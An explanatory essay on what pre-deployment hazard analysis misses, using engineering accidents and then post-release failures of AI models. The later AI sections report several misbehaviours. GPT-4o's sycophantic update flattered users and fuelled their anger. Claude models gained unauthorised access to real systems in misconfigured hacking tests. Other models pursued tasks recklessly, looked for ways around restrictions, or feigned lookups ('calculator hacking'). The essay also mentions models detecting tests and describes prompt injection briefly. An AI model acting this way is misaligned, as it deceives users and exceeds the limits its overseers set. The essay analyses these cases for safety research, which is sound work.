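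A crash database contains few near misses. A mandatory crash report prompted NHTSA to investigate a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in January 2026, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency learned of the school-bus problem, which involved no collision, from the news. Hospital incident reports have a similar gap. Jabin (2026) argues in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* that many problems with health software emerge only in routine care and that staff do not report all of them. Jabin recommends interviewing staff as well. The paper offers a method for studying incidents but does not estimate how many failures analysts miss.

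Frequent software changes make the mileage figures harder to interpret. At two million miles a week, the release behind the school-bus incidents covered roughly 18 million miles before Waymo replaced it. If no serious-injury crash occurs over that distance, it is just enough to show a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers have. It is far too short to support any conclusion about deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions, so a good average does not guarantee that the newest version is as safe.

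Changes in monitoring can also look like changes in safety. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. A district without cameras could have just as many violations and record almost none. Until a rule change in 2025, federal crash data included cases where a driverless car scraped its underside entering a car park. A later fall in reported crashes could therefore come partly from the new definition.

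Even the number of recalls depends on how companies classify repairs. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their count may omit faults that developers found in use and fixed. Waymo's safety board decided to call the school-bus repair a recall more than two weeks after the company had finished repairing its cars.

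## What accident and near-miss investigations show

After a major accident, investigators may spend months reconstructing what engineers had considered beforehand, whereas recall notices usually explain a failure in a page or two. Accident reports are therefore the best evidence on whether pre-deployment analysis missed serious accidents. The three accidents below show how an analysis can fail, but not how often, because they became famous partly for being instructive.

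### Ariane 501: the right variable, the wrong rocket

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The software tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the value was above 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. The conversion failed, and the system's computer shut itself down, as its specification required. Its backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

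The analysis came close to preventing the Ariane 5 software error. Engineers checked every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, but left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three, which included the horizontal velocity variable that later failed, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, which already used this system, the velocity value stayed within the limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the system's specification.

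The calculation aligned the system before lift-off and was not needed in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

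Ground testing could have revealed the fault. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the supplier could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They considered the units fully tested already, and the simulator's signals were too imprecise to check navigation accuracy. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the real units would have been better than none. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

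Ariane 5's first flight revealed a fault that people could have found without flying. Ariane 4's successful flights had provided no evidence of the fault because they never produced the values that triggered it.

The backup was useless because the designers had prepared only for random hardware failures. Leveson makes the same criticism of the engineering behind other spacecraft losses in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. FMEA and duplicate equipment work well for parts that wear out, but a software fault is a design error, and an identical backup will contain it too. An analyst asking how each Ariane unit might break would have missed that two working units could switch themselves off.

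Ariane's software had no safe response to an excessive velocity value, and gaps of this kind are common. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024) cites Prokop's study of software failures in 31 spaceflight systems and 24 systems from other industries. In 40 per cent of the failures, programmers had written no code for the situation that arose, while ordinary programming errors accounted for 18 per cent. But according to the same review, most studies attribute only about 10 per cent of spaceflight failures to software, so missing code explains only a small share of failures in space.

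### Aloha 243: when accepted knowledge is wrong

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death, and eight of the other 94 people on board suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

Boeing had expected any tear to stay small. Reinforcing straps at 10-inch intervals were meant to redirect a spreading crack so that a flap of skin would open and release the cabin pressure safely. Engineers tested the design by driving blades into pressurised sections, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights when its fuselage failed.

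*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls the Aloha accident an epistemic accident, one caused by a technological assumption that proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. Boeing's engineers believed that the number of pressure cycles determined how a fuselage aged, so they tested a new, properly glued section in a dry laboratory. The 19-year-old Aloha aircraft had flown for years in warm, salty air and came from an early production run with unreliable glue. Where the glue failed, the rivets took over the load, and tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes. These cracks could suddenly join into one crack too long for the fuselage's straps to stop.

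Downer argues that this problem affects all testing. Engineers cannot reproduce the whole world in a laboratory, so they must choose which conditions matter, and they base that choice on the theories they are trying to check. If a theory is wrong, the test may leave out the condition that would expose the error. Some accidents would therefore happen even if every engineer were careful. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer later applied the argument to nuclear reactors and other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic.

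Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to recur, because a mistaken belief about something like metal fatigue affects every aircraft whose design relies on it. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight. Another broke up in April, before investigators had worked out that stress at the corners of the square windows was cracking the fuselage. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience to check their theories against.

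Boeing's later experiments show that testing could have revealed the danger, but engineers would first have had to suspect what was wrong to design the right test. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* describes tests in pressure fixtures that the company built in 1989 and 1990. A 737 skin joint withstood a 40-inch crack and then flapped open safely. When engineers added small saw cuts to imitate fatigue at the rivet holes, a similar joint withstood only a 20-inch crack before failing suddenly. Yet the rear fuselage of a retired 737 that had made 59,000 flights flapped open safely after Boeing repeatedly pressurised it until it cracked naturally. Even after the accident, Maclin described the amount of cracking that prevents safe flapping as "perhaps unrealistic".

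The aircraft's service history makes the accident look more foreseeable. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case study *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glued design in 1972. By 1987, people had found fatigue cracks in four of the joints on aircraft in service. Boeing published instructions for inspecting all the joints, but the FAA ordered airlines to inspect only the two it considered most likely to crack. The joint that failed was not one of those two, though its counterpart on the other side of the fuselage had already cracked on other aircraft. A passenger boarding the flight saw a crack near the door but did not tell the crew.

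Aloha's aircraft also made about 50 per cent more flights between heavy inspections than Boeing intended, and fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights. The inspection schedule looked safer than it was because the airline did these inspections every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000. But Aloha's flights were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed.

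The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the airline's maintenance programme should have found the damage. It also listed the FAA's limited inspection order as a contributing factor (NTSB, 1989). Downer's description therefore fits the aircraft's designers better than those responsible for it in 1988. By then, operation had revealed the cracks, although the FAA says people did not yet fully understand how dangerous they were.

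Downer replies that the argument does not depend on Aloha. If even the best-supported engineering belief can be wrong, some accidents must result from well-supported beliefs that turn out to be wrong. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that these accidents are common. Downer considers them far fewer than avoidable accidents, many of which are caused by organisational mistakes.

### The 737 MAX: a listed hazard, rated too low

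Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, one sensor greatly overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS would act on a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two sensors.

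Boeing's hazard analysis included MCAS activating when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating meant that the event was unlikely and would have limited effects, such as less control over the aircraft or more work for the crew. Boeing based the rating on several assumptions, including that pilots would quickly notice movement of the stabiliser (the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled), counteract it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

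Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem given to the test pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt describing "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews faced.

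A simulator session that began with a broken sensor would have been a much better test. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) also discusses an earlier warning, a test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result described as "catastrophic".

The hazard was therefore on the list, but the analysts gave far too little weight to the possibility that pilots would not respond in time.

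The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss on the flight before it crashed. The sensor was wrong by the same 20 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. That crew noticed what was happening, switched off the electric trim that moved the stabiliser, and flew to their destination under manual control. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but none of these symptoms indicated that the nose had been repeatedly pushed down. The aircraft took off again with the fault still present.

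Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that someone had switched the trim back on by about half a minute before impact. Investigators had identified the danger quickly, but the temporary remedy still assumed that pilots would respond correctly under pressure, an assumption that had failed in the first crash.

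### Davis-Besse, eighteen months before Three Mile Island

Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them alone. Suppose a relief valve sticks open once in every 50 reactor-years, and one such event in 100 damages the core. In a country with 100 reactors, a valve will stick open about twice a year, but a core will be damaged only about once in 50 years. By investigating the stuck valves, engineers can learn about the hazard decades before they would expect an accident.

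On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. An instrument made the system look full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the core was not damaged.

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. He asked for clearer instructions on when operators could reduce emergency cooling, but the request stalled inside the company. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, while it was running at nearly full power. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two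 hours, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described how the warning had failed to reach the operators.

The exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island was new, but an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had already revealed its most dangerous part, and at least one engineer had written down both the danger and a remedy. This weakens Perrow's interpretation of Three Mile Island, his standard example of an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

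### Reporting without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

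The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and issues alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system is a good way to learn that a kind of mistake exists, but it cannot show how common it is because nobody knows what share of cases people report.

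Engineers also need reports because their own experience is limited. Driscoll estimates in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that a designer 20 years into a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working directly with real systems. A popular airliner fleet flies that many hours within days. A critical system may be allowed only one failure in 10 million to a billion hours. When a designer calls a failure "not credible", it often means only that the designer has never seen it.

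In one of Driscoll's examples, crews were fueling a Space Shuttle in May 2008 when its four main control computers began to disagree, until no two agreed. All four were working properly. A diode in a unit that sent them messages had cracked and was behaving like a capacitor, which distorted the signal so that different computers read it differently. Analysts doing a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would normally consider what happens if a diode fails, but few would consider what happens if it behaves like a different component. Single faults of this general type had defeated the four computers before, from other causes.

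Once-in-a-lifetime faults rarely become common knowledge. Driscoll lists several reasons: designers have no time to write papers, repair staff see symptoms but not causes, and companies dislike admitting failures. Driscoll thinks the main reason is that people don't consider such a rare fault worth reporting. But if thousands of engineers each see one and say nothing, the profession will keep underestimating how often "impossible" failures happen.

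### Turning near misses into probabilities

Since 1979, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, in which analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely a reported event at a plant was to lead to core damage. They treat the failures that occurred as given and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage counts as a precursor, and one with at least a one-in-1,000 chance counts as a significant precursor.

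Adding up these chances gives a rough accident rate:

$$\text{accidents per reactor-year} \approx \frac{\sum_i P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event } i)}{\text{reactor-years}}$$

Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident. By the 3/*p* rule, this shows only that the accident rate is probably below one in 333 reactor-years. But suppose the fleet also had one event with a 1 per cent chance of core damage and 20 events with a chance of one in 10,000 each. These probabilities add up to 0.012, which suggests a rate of about one accident in 83,000 reactor-years. This estimate is far more precise than the accident record alone could provide.

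However, this precision comes partly from the model, because analysts observe the events but calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. If analysts in 1977 had assumed that operators would keep the emergency cooling on, they would have rated the Davis-Besse event as much less dangerous than it was. Precursor analysis is therefore good at finding underestimated failure rates and unexpected combinations that have already begun to occur, but it is weaker when the model is wrong about what would have happened next.

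Near misses can make people overconfident. Each time a system survives one, managers may conclude that the safeguards work, as NASA did with damage to the Shuttle's O-rings before the Challenger accident and to its heat shield before the Columbia accident. Minor incidents may also have different causes from disasters. A hospital that eliminates most of its missed doses has not necessarily reduced the risk of a fatal overdose.

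### Hindsight and the search for one cause

An accident makes earlier warning signs stand out. Suppose a certain sign precedes nine out of ten accidents but also appears on one in 100 safe flights, and that one flight in a million ends in an accident. Ten million flights will include ten accidents, nine of them with the sign, and about 100,000 safe flights with the sign. Investigators will find that the sign preceded almost every accident, but someone who saw it before a flight would have faced only about a one-in-11,000 chance of an accident.

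Whether people should have acted on the sign depends on what responding 100,000 times would have required. Grounding an aircraft that repeatedly pitches down on its own is plainly worthwhile. Protecting the three unprotected Ariane variables also seems clearly worthwhile now, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board points out that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of possible problems. Nobody wrote a report on those, so the selection problem applies here too.

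Hindsight can also distort the judgment that an accident was unforeseeable. Investigators and companies may prefer to say that nobody could have known, because this avoids assigning blame. Downer acknowledges that people could use the idea of epistemic accidents to escape responsibility, and offers no simple rule for deciding which accidents qualify.

Another common mistake is to look for a single root cause. The Aloha accident had at least four plausible ones: bad glue, a mistaken theory of cracking, poor maintenance and an inspection order that was too narrow. Each needs a different remedy, so an investigator who stops at maintenance will recommend better inspections but leave the theory uncorrected. In several of the five spacecraft accidents that Leveson studied, investigators blamed software but never looked closely at how it had been developed, so they could not explain why someone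 had made the error or why nobody had caught it.

The percentage of accidents attributed to "inadequate hazard analysis" depends partly on how far back investigators trace the causes. If they blame the Aloha accident on poor maintenance, the cracks count as a hazard that analysts foresaw but inspectors failed to find, whereas blaming the mistaken theory makes the accident a failure of the analysis itself.

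### Reports that nobody files or uses

Most incidents never reach a reporting system. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff often did not realise they were supposed to report the harm. Near misses are probably reported even less often, because no harm draws attention to them.

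Even when staff report incidents, the reports may not be useful. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues, 2012) examined 3,142 incidents that surgical staff at a Scottish teaching hospital reported between 2004 and 2009. Staff had classed 81 as serious, but 19 of these did not meet the hospital's criteria. Vital details were missing from 31 of the 81 reports. In later interviews, 43 per cent of the people who had reported or investigated these incidents could not remember the full details or did not remember the incident at all.

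The hospital investigated 47 of the 81 incidents and changed its practice after only 12. The same wards kept reporting similar incidents. One successful investigation concerned a keyhole hernia operation in which a trainee had pierced the patient's bowel without noticing. The hospital then required trainees to complete at least 100 such operations under supervision before doing one alone, and surgeons to check the bowel before closing. But staff who had not taken part in the investigations told the researchers that most changes addressed only one aspect of a problem.

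These figures come from one department, and Khorsandi and colleagues relied partly on people's memories of events up to five years old. Even so, 12 changes from 81 serious reports is a poor result. This matters when comparing what analysis and operation reveal, because a hospital or plant that records a failure but changes nothing has not made anyone safer, as happened at Davis-Besse.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Jabin notes that routine debriefings among clinical staff tend to reveal problems with teamwork and internal organisation, while incident reports more often describe problems with care processes and the movement of patients through the hospital. A hospital that uses only one of these sources will get a distorted picture of what goes wrong.

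### Collecting AI incidents

Incident reporting for AI is much newer. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, contains more than 1,000 incidents, which volunteers and editors have compiled mostly from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both help show what kinds of harm occur. But journalists choose stories that are new or shocking, so a common failure may disappear from the record once it stops being news.

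Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

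In the United States, the clearest duties to report incidents come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

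These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires consequences such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. In California, the theft of a model's internal parameters counts only if it results in death or injury. California also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The faulty GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 (discussed later) would probably not have met either definition, although millions of people had used it.

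No general reporting system for AI yet combines confidential reports from individual staff, protection from penalties and published lessons, as aviation's does. California keeps companies' reports out of public records and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so a developer may not learn enough from a competitor's failure to avoid repeating it. Anyone can read public incident databases, but an entry based on a news story seldom identifies the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, or the technical cause.

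The public databases also lack the usage figures needed to calculate a failure rate, though developers have them. If reports about a chatbot double in a year while its use triples, the failure rate may have fallen by a third, or users may have become less likely to report failures.

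## Failures of general-purpose AI models found after release

Some AI developers have published post-mortems, or reports on what went wrong, with details that the public incident databases lack. They cover failures of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for anything from private advice to long software projects. Developers choose which failures to write about, so readers can learn from post-mortems how tests miss a failure, but not how often that happens.

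### Why these models are hard to analyse in advance

An analyst can check an infusion pump against a specification that requires it to deliver the rate the user typed. Nobody can write a specification that covers every request a person might make to a chatbot. The Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave, discourages flattery, but that principle is too general to determine when encouragement becomes flattery.

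The inputs to general-purpose models are also open-ended. Designers of a driverless car define the roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to work, called its operational design domain, and can analyse hazards within those limits. General-purpose models have no such limits, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risk intractable to evaluate because each of their countless uses brings its own hazards.

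Developers also shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that emerged this way. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 per cent more often. Investigators eventually traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

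The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, although the developers had applied the reward only to answers given with it. An analyst who read the scoring rules would have had little reason to predict either effect. Employees and users noticed the goblins, but investigators found the cause only months later. By then OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins.

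Frequent updates make any analysis of a model go out of date sooner. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Developers also connect models to tools and give them memory that persists across conversations. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that tests of single answers miss risks that build up over long interactions, and that tools let a model act on its mistakes, for example by altering data. Their article is a perspective piece without new measurements, but several failures from 2026 match the risks they describe.

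### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had generally done well in the company's offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on prepared prompts. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it.

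The numbers were favourable, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same result. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault raised the score that testers were using to find faults. In Ashmore's terms, the testers lacked a reliable oracle, a way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and more trials cannot provide one. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training and trial thus both relied on users' approval, so the trial shared the training's weakness, much as Ariane 5's backup ran the same faulty software as the main unit.

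In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is close to what Leveson calls a component-interaction accident.

The problem became clear about two days after the update was in full use. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

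Sycophancy was a known hazard. Staff had discussed it for some time, researchers were studying related problems, and the Model Spec discouraged it. In NASA's terms, the risk was underappreciated. OpenAI had not fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone choosing a title for a poem.

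OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, invite volunteers to try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. The sycophancy tests target a failure the company now knows about, so giving weight to testers who can't yet explain their unease is more likely to catch the next one, although it will also delay some harmless updates.

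### Disclosures in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
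|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned less by default, to save time | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A fault repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its messages short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

In the first case, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse answers but much shorter waits, and the company misjudged whether its users would prefer better answers or shorter waits.

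The second was an ordinary bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software should have cleared old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Even with complaints coming in, engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

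Anthropic had tried the third change internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it had chosen. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. A test could therefore have revealed this problem before release.

Pre-deployment analysis might have caught the second failure. When engineers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and the related code it needed for context, the model found the fault. The older Opus 4.6 missed it. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the change was faulty. A fair test would also include harmless changes, to show how often the model raises false alarms.

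More serious failures came to light that summer. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with exercises in which the model tries to break into a practice system. An outside partner had set up some of these exercises incorrectly, so models that were told they had no internet access actually had it. In four incidents, which involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

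Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. That search had overlooked some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The 481 million figure is a poor measure of how often such an incident could have happened, because the company deliberately searched broadly and most of those transcripts did not come from similar exercises.

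These incidents belong partly to testing and partly to operation, because the mistake in the set-up turned a test of the models into real use. Nobody noticed for months. As with the sepsis tool, the failure stayed hidden until someone examined the results.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. But it had already reported milder forms of both underlying problems, reckless pursuit of a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. As with sycophancy, the developers knew about this kind of failure but underestimated how bad it could get.

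The most severe incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, but the gap was within normal variation and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. As in the GPT-4o decision, the company gave more weight to a clear preference among people who had tried the model than to a weak warning.

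OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use by employees, before any wider release, the model often looked for ways around restrictions that had usually made earlier models give up. OpenAI's evaluations, which were designed for models that work on shorter tasks, had missed this behavior. The company paused access and built new tests based on what had happened.

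### Replaying real conversations

The main way researchers try to catch such failures before release is by replaying past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* evaluates one version of this method, in which researchers at OpenAI take conversations with an existing model, delete its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Software then searches the new replies for misbehaviour and counts each kind. After release, the researchers make the same counts on real traffic and compare the two sets.

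OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. In 13 cases of prohibited content, the rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, and replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. The company's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was right in seven, about as many as guessing would get.

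The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. Researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked. If they had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of the mismatch between the simulation and the service.

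Replay showed no clear overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had adjusted the method after that model's release. Most of the other forecasts were retrospective.

Models now often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Replaying past conversations as tests reduces this problem because the replays closely resemble real conversations.

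The same study contains some of the best evidence against the claim that use keeps revealing new failures. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the 1.3 million conversations. This was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and which replay would have exposed before release. They found no new kinds when they searched GPT-5.4's real traffic.

That result covers a narrow range of failures. The researchers left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, and most of the serious failures of 2026 involved models that act through tools. The goblins spread during the same months but did not count as misalignment. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had also decided that a new behaviour rarer than about one case in 33,000 would not contradict their prediction.

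OpenAI does not expect its replay experiments to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts that extrapolate from close calls, discussed earlier, are one way to estimate the risk of these rarer failures.

Replaying sessions in which a model used tools is harder, because the model could alter files or send messages during the test. Researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using past records and a copy of the relevant code. They asked a third model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time when the second model had all these aids, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 11.6 per cent of the time when it had none.

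Outsiders can't see companies' private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for an independent auditor to tell a common problem from a rare one.

OpenAI has since used replay before releasing new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on safety testing for that family of models, forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. The company had not yet been able to check the forecasts it published for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison.

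### Hazards that developers foresaw

Post-mortems leave out the failures that developers prevented. One hazard they have worked on for years is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it obeys the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI tested successive models against known attacks of this kind, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Where the attack was hidden | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
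|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Search results and other tools | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

OpenAI made this large improvement before releasing each new model. But the attacks were already known, and real attackers look for others. Kasneci and Kasneci also cite 2023 research that demonstrated prompt injection against applications already in use. The developers of later models started with that knowledge, as Delta's engineers started with knowledge gained from Thor's failures.

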